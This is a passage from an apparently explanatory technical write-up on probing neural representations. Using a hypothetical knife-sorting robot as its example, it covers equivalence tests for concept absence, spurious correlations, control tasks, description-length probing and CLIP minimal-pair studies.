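2. Calculate the upper confidence limit, AUC + 1.645 × SE. This is the upper end of a 90% confidence interval.
3. Conclude that the probe's true AUC is below 0.60 only if the upper limit is below 0.60.

Running this alongside the ordinary test gives four possible outcomes:

| Positives and negatives | Measured AUC | 90% interval | Conclusion |
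|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.53 | 0.43–0.63 | inconclusive |
| 500 and 500 | 0.52 | 0.49–0.55 | not above chance, and too small to matter |
| 500 and 500 | 0.55 | 0.52–0.58 | above chance, but too small to matter |
| 500 and 500 | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 | above chance, and possibly large enough to matter |

The first two scores are almost the same, and neither is significant, but only the second supports a claim of absence. If the true AUC is 0.5, the engineers need about 103 items of each kind for an 80% chance of an upper limit below 0.60.

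Choosing the bound is the hard part, because ruling out an AUC of 0.90 may not be enough even if the listing system proposes only concepts that it can read with at least that AUC. An encoder that separates sharp from blunt items perfectly in one image out of ten can have an overall AUC of 0.60, and the listing system might find the concept if given images that show the edge. The engineers should therefore set a low bound or first remove images in which the edge is hidden.

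Researchers should also set the bound before seeing the data, since they can always find one afterward that the results satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margins its data would have met, but uses them only to describe which effects the data exclude. One replication could exclude only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more, so the paper calls the result inconclusive. When *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied equivalence tests to replications in cancer biology, 11 studies gave no evidence for either the presence or absence of an effect.

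Even a successful equivalence test shows only that this fitted probe has a low AUC. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which test images were chosen, but not for a probe that had too few training examples to find the right direction. The engineers can check for this by fitting the probe on increasing numbers of images. If the AUC is still rising at the largest number, they should collect more images before concluding anything about the encoder.

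### How much a failed probe should change our minds

The value of a failed probe depends on how often it would fail in each case. If the concept is absent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate fails 95% of the time. If the concept is present, the test fails with probability 1 − power. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(absent | failed) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 1 − power)

With 50% power, this is 0.95/1.45, or about 66%. With 95% power, it is 0.95/1.00, or 95%. The third column below applies if the engineers start out 80% confident that the concept is present, perhaps because the encoder was trained on a broad collection of images. The last column gives the true AUC at which a test with 50 positives and 50 negatives would have each level of power.

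| Power | Probability of absence, starting at 50% | Starting at 20% | True AUC, 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 32% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 83% | 54% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 95% | 83% | 0.69 |

The same failed probe can therefore be strong evidence against the presence of a concept that would give an AUC of 0.69, but weak evidence against one that would give 0.60. Here, "absent" means that the probe's scores are unrelated to the concept, and "present" means that the concept is strong enough to give the stated AUC.

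In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor to get the posterior odds. For a failed probe, the Bayes factor is the probability of failure if the concept is absent divided by the probability of failure if it is present. This equals 0.95/(1 − power), which is 1.9 at 50% power and 19 at 95%. Halsey cites a recommendation to treat a Bayes factor of 3 as moderate evidence for the null hypothesis and 10 as strong evidence. By that standard, a failed probe is strong evidence of absence only when its power is above about 90%.

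Recording only "failed" discards useful information, because with 50 items of each kind, scores of 0.50 and 0.59 are both failures. Halsey also describes likelihood ratios, which compare how well two specific hypotheses predict the observed result. If the true AUC is either 0.50 (the concept is absent) or 0.64 (it is present), then under the normal approximation a score of 0.50 favours absence by about 22 to 1. A score of 0.59 favours presence by about 2 to 1, even though it is not significant, so treating it as evidence that sharpness is missing would be a mistake.

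### Repeated seeds and repeated photographs

All these calculations assume independent test examples. Researchers often repeat cross-validation with several random seeds, each of which divides the same examples differently, and average the results. Averaging five runs reduces the standard deviation by less than a factor of √5, because every run uses the same 300 examples. If those examples happen to make the probe look good, they will tend to do so however the researchers divide them.

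Hai and Li ran their full procedure on random noise, where any detection is a false alarm. An earlier version of their code had treated five seeds as independent, which produced false alarms 22–37% of the time at a nominal rate of 5%. The 37% came from a setting in which they deliberately duplicated examples, and the highest rate elsewhere was 32%. We would expect roughly this much error. If all five runs gave the same answer, treating them as independent would divide the threshold by √5, lowering it from 1.645 to 0.74 standard deviations, and noise exceeds that 23% of the time.

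Using σ₀ without the division still gave false alarms 7–11% of the time in the settings without duplicates. Cross-validation trains several probes on overlapping data, so their scores are not independent, and the standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀. Hai and Li therefore use 1.4σ₀, which lowered the false alarm rate to 2–4% but nearly doubles the number of examples needed for the same power. With a single held-out test set, σ₀ doesn't need this correction.

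Repeated photographs cause similar trouble. Ten photographs of one knife contain less information than photographs of ten knives. As a rough guide, if each item has m photographs whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of photographs is the total divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 items, ten photographs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between photographs of the same item, the divisor is 5.5, so the 2,000 photographs carry about as much information as 364 independent ones. If half the items are sharp, the smallest detectable AUC is about 0.58. The engineers would get 0.53 if they counted every photograph as independent. They can estimate the uncertainty more directly with a bootstrap that resamples items, keeping each item's photographs together.

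The right unit of observation depends on the question. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used an equivalence test to compare linear and neural-network probes across ten language models. Its question was about models in general, so it averaged the results over seeds within each model and treated each model as one observation. The robot's engineers have one encoder and want to know about items, so each item should count as one observation.

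### Many layers and many concepts

Engineers who test many layers or concepts will get some successes by chance. With 24 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. When Hai and Li ran groups of 24 tests on pure noise with the uncorrected σ₀, 83–95% of the groups had at least one false alarm, because each test's false-alarm rate was already above its nominal level.

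The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This prevents most false alarms but makes the probe more likely to miss a concept that is there, so a failure can provide almost no evidence of absence. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, correcting for 24 tests raises the AUC needed to pass from 0.60 to 0.67. For a concept with a true AUC of 0.64, power falls from 80% to about 35%. If the prior probability of absence is 50%, a failure then raises it to only 61%, compared with 83% without the correction.

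The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the detections rather than the chance of any false alarm. Of 162 detections in Hai and Li's experiments with different purities, 159 remained after Benjamini–Hochberg and 109 after Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg is probably better for an initial search for candidate concepts, since the engineers can retest its detections on new items.

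The choice of layer also affected Hai and Li's scores. When they probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base with 30% of the sentences mentioning the attribute, the last layer was never the best. The best layer's AUC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's, and in five of eight cases the best layer was the first or second.

To claim that sharpness is too weak to matter at any layer, the engineers can run an equivalence test at each one and require all of them to pass. They don't need to divide the 5% by the number of layers. If the true AUC is at or above the bound at even one layer, that layer's test will wrongly pass at most 5% of the time, so all the tests will pass together at most 5% of the time. This is called an intersection–union test, and *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses the same reasoning to combine its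 upper and lower tests. One inconclusive layer blocks the claim, however, so the engineers need enough test items to give every layer a good chance of passing.

Errors accumulate when engineers test many concepts separately. If they screen 1,000 concepts and 300 of them have a true AUC exactly at the bound, the tests will wrongly dismiss about 15. The engineers should test a concept again on new items before ruling it out, especially if missing it could lead to a blade injury.

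## Can a probe succeed when the concept is missing?

A probe can succeed even when the representation lacks the concept. This false presence can arise because the probe relies on another property that tends to accompany the concept, or because it has memorised the examples' labels.

### Properties that accompany the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced this error on purpose. One of their datasets, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and the main task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The concept was negation, meaning that the second sentence contains a word such as "no", "never" or "nothing". To get an encoder without this concept, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language network similar to BERT, on pairs that had no negation words. They then fitted linear probes for negation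 on several sets of examples, which differed in how often contradiction and negation went together:

κ = share of examples on which the main-task label and the concept label agree

A κ of 0.5 means that the two labels are uncorrelated, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. At 0.5 the probe's accuracy was about 50%, as we would expect if the representation lacked negation. Accuracy rose with κ, although the researchers trained the encoder the same way each time. They got the same result with artificial sentences, where the main task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length.

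The encoder represents contradiction because its training required it. A probe that predicts "negation" whenever the representation indicates a contradiction is therefore right on a share κ of the examples, or 80% when κ is 0.8. RoBERTa's pretraining text contained many negations, so its representation may have kept some trace of them after fine-tuning that a linear probe did not detect. But such a trace would not explain why the score depended on the mix of examples.

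In the sorting robot's training set, κ is 1 for red and sharp, so a sharpness probe that detects only redness gets a perfect score there. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the everyday parallel of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available where it was printed but does not represent it.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that a probe can use the wrong property even when the right one is present and would classify every example correctly. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data, under mild conditions, if training continues long enough.) Suppose an encoder has one activation for sharpness and one for redness, and the engineers fit a probe to four items:

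| Item | Sharpness | Redness | Score from sharpness alone | Score from both, (sharpness + redness)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red scissors (sharp) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Steel knife (sharp) | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Grey spoon (blunt) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Red ball (blunt) | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Sharpness alone classifies every item correctly, and so does sharpness combined with redness. But adding redness moves the nearest item from 1 to 1.41 away from the boundary, so the max-margin probe gives the two activations equal weight. It then misclassifies a glass shard with a sharpness of 0.5 and a redness of −1 as blunt, with a score of −0.35. Red and sharp are uncorrelated overall, since they agree on only two of the four items. The probe still uses redness because those two items, the scissors and the spoon, are the closest to the boundary when it uses sharpness alone.

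Erasing the direction a suspect probe found is not a reliable way to check whether a model uses a concept. One erasure method repeatedly fits a linear probe and removes the direction it uses. If accuracy on the main task then drops, researchers conclude that the model was using the concept. Kumar and colleagues applied this method to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so erasure should not have affected the main task. On MultiNLI, main-task accuracy still eventually fell to chance at every κ they tried except 0.5, because the probes had relied partly on main-task features. Similarly, if the robot's engineers erased the direction found by a "sharpness" probe that really detects redness, the robot would start making mistakes, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that it had represented sharpness.

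### Truth, negation and neighbouring words

Researchers have trained probes on language models' activations to try to detect whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on simple negated statements and found that they generalised poorly. One possible reason is that a probe may have learned which words are associated with each other. Such a probe would correctly label "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is in Japan" false, so on statements without negation it could be mistaken for a probe for truth. But it would wrongly label "Paris is not in France" true and "Paris is not in Japan" false, because negation changes whether a statement is true without changing which places it mentions.

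In this invented case, the probe would score 0% on negated statements, rather than the 50% expected by chance. A score well below chance means that the probe has found something systematic, but its relation to the label has reversed. If the engineers average over plain and negated statements, they will see 50% and may wrongly conclude that the probe found nothing.

A probe may also be able to infer a concept from the surrounding words. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained a small neural network to name a nearby word, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using only BERT's vector for a single word. At the best layer for each task, it named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. Before the first layer, where each vector has no information from other words' vectors, accuracy for all neighbours was between 6%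 and 12%.

Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a probe given only one word's vector could recover grammar from information about the neighbouring words in that vector, even if the encoder has not encoded the grammar itself. If the previous word is "the", for example, the current word is unlikely to be a verb. Many researchers had assumed that a probe's success on a single vector meant the encoder must have encoded the grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann call their alternative the context-only hypothesis and argue that a study claiming to find linguistic structure should be able to reject it. Their experiment shows that information about neighbouring words is available to a probe, but not that grammar probes rely on it.

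For a candidate list, it may not matter how a probe recovers a concept if the method keeps working on new inputs. But the method can fail when the surroundings change. The vector for one patch of an image can contain information about nearby patches, so a sharpness probe fitted to photographs of kitchens might detect chopping boards instead of sharpness. It would then fail on the robot's belt, which has no chopping boards.

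### How much correlation does it take?

Probes for concepts that the model does represent seem to work despite some correlation between concepts in the training data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar, which let them label each sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They fitted linear probes to the activations of two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how closely each probe's output followed the concept it was meant to detect. The results held steady until the correlation in the training sentences reached 0.5, and then got worse.

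This is fairly good news, though the sentences were simple and the study covered only four concepts. In further experiments, when Mueller and colleagues changed activations to alter one concept, they often altered unrelated ones too. Those results concern features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn features without labels, so they do not show that the probes mixed up the concepts.

The tolerance for correlations of up to 0.5 probably does not carry over to a test for absence. Both models represented all four concepts in a form that linear probes could read, so each probe had something better to use than the correlated concept. If the concept is missing, the correlated one may be all there is. For two yes-or-no properties that are each true half the time,

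κ = (1 + correlation) / 2

so at a correlation of 0.5 they agree on 75% of examples. A probe that detected only the wrong property would score 75%, and the engineers could easily mistake this for a moderately good reading of the right one.

### Breaking the correlation

The remedy is to test the probe on examples where the two properties come apart. For the robot, these are sharp items that are not red and red items that are not sharp. Suppose red and sharp agree on 900 of 1,000 test items:

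| What the probe detects | Accuracy on the 900 | Accuracy on the other 100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness only | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Sharpness, with 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The overall scores are identical, so the engineers need to report the accuracy for each combination of colour and sharpness. Kumar and colleagues turn this comparison into a spuriousness score:

spuriousness = |1 − (probe's accuracy on the exceptions) / (clean probe's accuracy on the exceptions)|

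The exceptions are the 100 items on which the properties disagree. The clean probe is fitted on data in which the correlated property never varies, such as items that are all grey, so redness cannot improve its accuracy. If the clean probe is right on 90% of the exceptions, the redness probe has a spuriousness score of 1 and the sharpness probe a score of 0. If the clean probe does no better than guessing, the engineers have no good evidence that the encoder represents sharpness, whatever the original probe scored.

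Sometimes no such examples exist. As Mueller and colleagues note, no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but a few examples in which they differ can be enough in theory. The engineers can make some by buying unpainted blades and painting a few spoons red. Three of each would help. A probe that detected only redness would get all six wrong, and one that gave random answers would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. Both kinds are necessary, because a probe that labeled everything sharp would pass a test made up only of blades. But six correct answers would not show that the probe is accurate, since a probe with a true accuracy of 61% would get all six right about 5% of the time.

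If the engineers cannot make examples either, they should not record sharpness as covered. They can list "red, or something that always came with red" as a single unresolved candidate, so that the person choosing at least knows the question is still open given the data. Because missing a blade could cause harm, it would be sensible to proceed as if the encoder lacked sharpness.

The engineers can only separate sharpness from properties they think of. If every unpainted blade they buy is shiny and every red spoon is dull, a probe that detects shine will pass the new test. Engineers who claim that the encoder represents sharpness should therefore name the alternatives they ruled out, much as those who claim a concept is absent should name the family of probes they used.

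### Fitting any labels at all

A probe with enough weights can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the inputs. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide N points in d dimensions into two labelled groups. If the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane, the number is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, out of 16 possible labellings. For the four corners of a square, the two that no straight line can produce are those that give opposite corners the same label, like the invented encoder whose items were sharp when a × b was +1.

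When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2ᴺ, so a linear probe can fit every labelling. The standard version of BERT produces vectors of 768 numbers. If the engineers have 700 examples, the probe has 768 weights and a constant with which to satisfy 700 equations. It can therefore reach 100% accuracy on those examples even if the engineers chose every label by tossing a coin.

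| Examples, in 768 dimensions | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 700 | 100% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | 0.004% |

Scoring the probe on held-out examples solves the most obvious part of this problem. If the labels are independent coin tosses, a probe that fitted 700 of them perfectly will get only about half of the next 700 right. Held-out scoring does not help when the fitting and test sets share a misleading pattern, such as every sharp item being red, or when the same things recur in both sets and the probe can memorise them.

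### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They studied probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language network that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. Their method has four steps:

1. Give each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each of the 45 tags is about as common as in the real data.
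2. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and score it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Most words in the held-out sentences also appear in the training sentences, which means that memorising them pays off. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

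| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network gained only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task, but it was far better at memorising. It also often mislabelled singular names as plural when they ended in "s", as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suggest it detected plural endings and names separately and combined them itself, which would mean some of its answers came from the probe's own computation.

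The robot's engineers could assign random labels by kind of item, for example calling all spoons "sharp" and all scissors "blunt". If a probe learns these labels well, its success on the real labels could come from recognising kinds of item. The engineers should hold out whole kinds anyway, and doing so removes most of the benefit of memorising them.

Several researchers have objected to control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the random task is too unlike language to be a good comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal model memorises each word's tag and assigns the most common tag to unfamiliar words.

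*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It would have ranked last in selectivity among the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this doubt. Their linear probe's accuracy on random tags was about 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second, because word identity is easier to read from the first. Low selectivity may therefore reflect what is easy to read from the representation, and it is not evidence that the concept is absent.

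Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard baseline, and write that a high value indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong. A linear probe that detects redness would score 100% on sharpness in the robot's training set and much worse on random labels for kinds of item. Its selectivity would be high even if the encoder did not represent sharpness, because control tasks detect memorisation but not correlation.

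### Counting the bits

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort by imagining that Alice wants to send a list of labels to Bob. Both already have the representations, and only Alice has the labels. The easier it is to predict the labels from the representations, the fewer bits she has to send. In one version, the online code, they proceed as follows:

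1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and how to train it.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
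5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with larger blocks until Bob has every label, and add up the bits.

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 sharpness labels and send them in blocks of 10, 90 and 900. With a probe that learns quickly, the labels in each block might take an average of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 bits, for a total of 10 + 36 + 180 = 226 bits. With a slower probe, the averages might be 1, 0.95 and 0.5 bits, for a total of about 546. The two probes could still have similar accuracy after training on all the labels.

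The other version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to a suitable precision, then adds the bits needed to send the labels using that probe. A pattern that takes many precise weights to express therefore has a long code, even if the resulting predictions are excellent.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a neural network probe that had two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy and the length of the variational code, in thousands of bits:

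| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so no probe can tell when "love" is a noun and when it is a verb. A word's random tag is also the same in every sentence, and accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones in eight of ten probe designs. The code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten, which showed that they were still easier to learn.

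Description length also separates trained encoders from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but randomised the layers above them, the best part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code length grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

The method assumes that learning a pattern from few examples is a sign that the representation contains it. Kunz and Kuhlmann object to a similar assumption in studies that limit a probe's training data, because nobody has shown how small the training set must be to stop a probe from learning the task by itself. Correlated properties are a more serious problem for the robot. If the encoder represents redness clearly, a probe will learn to use it to predict "sharp" from the first few items in the training set, and every later label will take almost no bits to encode. The code will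 be very short, but its length will reflect how easy it is to detect red.

### Shuffling within a colour

A control can test whether a probe relies on a known correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning succeeds more often than copying later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. Shuffling preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels.

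At the layers reported in the main text, all 50 original probes had a higher AUC than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes detected more than position, though they could still depend on some other property that differs between states at the same position.

The robot's engineers can do the same with colour by shuffling the sharpness labels among the red items and separately among the rest. Suppose 450 of 500 red items are sharp, and 50 of 500 other items are. After the shuffle, no probe can do better on new items than guessing from the colour, which is right 90% of the time. A probe that detects only redness also scores 90% on the real labels, so the difference is zero. A perfect sharpness probe scores 100% on the real labels, so the difference is ten points.

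In the robot's original training set, every red item is sharp and every other item is blunt, so shuffling labels within a colour changes none of them. The difference is then zero however well the encoder represents sharpness, so the engineers should count how many labels the shuffle changed before drawing any conclusion from the difference.

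## What do minimal pairs show about what a representation cannot tell apart?

To make a minimal pair for sharpness, the engineers can photograph a knife before and after grinding its edge flat. The knife's colour, handle and size stay the same, so a probe that detects only redness gives the same output for both photographs. Minimal pairs therefore help separate sharpness from the properties that usually accompany it, including ones the engineers have not thought of.

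A minimal pair can also prove a kind of absence without any probe. If an encoder f gives two inputs x and x′ the same vector, then for every function g that works from the vector,

g(f(x)) = g(f(x′))

No function g of the vector, whether a weighted sum, a neural network or a language model, could separate the robot's glass shard from the smooth pebble, because their vectors were identical. But the proof covers only those two inputs and the vector that the engineers compared. If that vector is an average over image patches, it can match for two inputs even when their patches differ.

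### Nearly the same is not the same

Exact matches are hard to find, so researchers usually look for vectors that are close. They often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two vectors of length 1,

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

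Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can still be easy to tell apart. The distance between them is √0.1, or about 0.32. Whether that is large depends on how much vectors vary along the line between them for other reasons, such as lighting. If this variation is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, the two vectors are more than six standard deviations apart, and a linear probe with its threshold halfway between them makes about one error in 1,300.

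| Cosine similarity | Distance | Errors if the noise is 0.05 | Errors if the noise is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.08% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 8% | 41% |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 33% | 47% |

A high cosine similarity can also come from a component that all the vectors share. Suppose every sharp item has the vector (10, 1) and every blunt item has (10, −1). The cosine similarity between sharp and blunt is 0.98, yet the second activation separates them perfectly. If we subtract the average vector, (10, 0), the similarity becomes −1.

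CLIP, a network that learns by matching images to captions, has a shared component of this kind. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) explains that its image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, so two images are naturally closer to each other than an image is to a text. In the related models SigLIP and SigLIP2, many pairs of images from the same class were less similar than some pairs from different classes. Methods designed to avoid comparing images with images did no better than a simple linear discriminant fitted to the image vectors. So raw similarity can be a poor guide to what a fitted linear reader could recover.

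### Pairs that CLIP places close together

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for confusable images automatically. They compared images from two large collections and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. The two images in a pair can differ in many ways, so the pairs are not minimal, but the search needs no labels and no prior idea of which concept might be missing.

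For 150 of these pairs, the researchers looked for the detail that CLIP seemed to overlook and wrote a simple question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" They asked vision-language models these questions and gave credit for a pair only if the model answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25% on pairs, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. These systems date from 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

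GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and written text. The researchers then tested whether ten CLIP-style models could match pairs of images to short descriptions. OpenAI's original CLIP got 19.3% of the pairs right, and the best model got 39.3%. Tong and colleagues concluded that larger networks and more training data helped with only two of the patterns, colour and the state of an object. But each pattern had only 15 pairs. On orientation, one CLIP model scored 13.3% and its higher-resolution version scored 0%, a difference of two pairs.

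"Eyes Wide Shut?" argues that if two visibly different images have similar CLIP vectors, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously. That would follow if the vectors were identical, but a similarity of 0.95 may leave plenty of room for the difference. The paper also gives evidence that CLIP was partly responsible for errors in models built on it. Two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. Replacing some of LLaVA's CLIP features with DINOv2 features improved its answers about visual details, though it made the model worse at following instructions. These results suggest that the details were harder to use in CLIP's vectors, but not that they were missing.

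Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, studied two of the benchmark's questions that a later model, LLaVA-Next-8B, answered incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts active in the model's CLIP encoder. One question asked whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand. The model answered "surface", although concepts for knitted gloves were active, and it answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". The other image showed an elderly person standing with a walker. Concepts for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and the model changed its answer from "sitting" to "standing" when the researchers removed them. The encoder represented a useful cue in the first case and a misleading one in the second, so a wrong answer on a CLIP-blind pair can have different causes. Two hand-picked cases can't show how common either problem is.

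The choice of reference model limits which gaps the search can find. If neither CLIP nor DINOv2 separates the shard from the pebble, the search will miss the pair. DINOv2's similarities also miss some differences, as *Same Space or Not* (2026) illustrates. Each of its questions shows four images, one of which contradicts the other three about the layout or contents of a scene. The researchers had 17 encoders, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, pick the image least similar on average to the other three. The encoders were right 16.9% to 21.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 97% for people. On questions in which the change was a swap, no encoder scored above 9.9%.

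People can serve as the reference instead. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) collected image pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, then kept those that looked clearly different to a person. The robot's engineers could do the same with photographs from the belt. If a person sees a sharp item in one photograph and a blunt item in the other, but the encoder's vectors for the two are very close, sharpness is a good concept to test next.

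### Which colour goes with which shape?

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) shows that a similarity test can be misleading. The paper studies binding, which means connecting each property to the right object. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere differs from an image of a blue cube and a red sphere only in which colour goes with which shape. Earlier researchers had found that CLIP often matches such an image to the wrong caption, and had compared CLIP to a "bag of words", a list of words without their order.

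Koishigarina and colleagues first repeated that test. They gave CLIP each image with its correct caption and a caption with the colours swapped, and counted how often the correct one had the higher cosine similarity to the image. They then froze the encoders and, for each kind of object, fitted a linear probe to predict that object's colour from the image vector alone. No combination of colours and objects appeared in both the training and test sets. They did the same with the caption vectors.

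The images came from three artificial collections. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has animals with one of four colours or textures, but the left animal is always blue or grass-textured and the right one always red or stone-textured, so a probe could infer the answer partly from an animal's position. The researchers made PUG:SPARE, with eight colours, to remove that shortcut. These are the shares of correct answers on test examples, except that the last column is a calculation for a representation that records which colours are present but not where they belong:

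| Collection | Choosing between captions | Probe on images | Probe on captions | Knowing only the two colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The model chose between captions with close to chance accuracy, yet the binding could be decoded almost perfectly from either vector alone. After fine-tuning for the task, the image encoder scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so the frozen encoder was already close to the ceiling.

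The floor was set at random guessing among the possible colours, which gives 0.12 on CLEVR. That is too low, because a probe can do much better by knowing which two colours are in the image, without any information about which object has which. In one CLEVR image out of eight, both objects have the same colour, so knowing the colours is enough to answer correctly. In the other images, the probe can choose one of the two at random, which gives an overall score of 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.56. The result of 0.96 is still far above this.

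### An encoder with no reason to keep the concept

The researchers also built a reference encoder to see how the probe would score without the concept. They reset CLIP's image and text encoders to random weights and trained them on CLEVR to predict which colours were present, a task that doesn't require connecting colours to objects. Linear probes for binding then scored 0.66 on images and 0.85 on text.

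The reference encoder's score is a more informative baseline than random guessing because it shows how well the same probe does on a trained encoder that never needed the concept. The image result, 0.66, is not far above the calculated floor of 0.56, and the original CLIP's 0.96 is well above both. If a sharpness probe scored about the same on the robot's encoder as on a reference encoder like this one, the engineers would have a much better reason to suspect that sharpness is absent than a low score alone would give them.

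The text result shows that such a reference encoder may not lack the concept. At 0.85, the text vectors must have carried a good deal of binding, although nothing in the training required it. Training may also give a network no reason to discard a concept it doesn't need. The engineers can instead build a reference that lacks the concept by construction, for example by replacing each representation with a list of the colours and shapes in the image, so that two scenes with swapped colours have exactly the same vector.

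Koishigarina and colleagues also tested the original encoder on CLEVR scenes with two to ten objects. As the number of objects rose, accuracy on the image vectors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while accuracy on the text vectors stayed above 0.8. The scoring also became stricter, because when a scene had several cubes, the probe had to get all their colours right. So binding that is easy to read in simple scenes can be much harder to read in crowded ones, and the engineers should make their pairs from images as cluttered as those from the belt.

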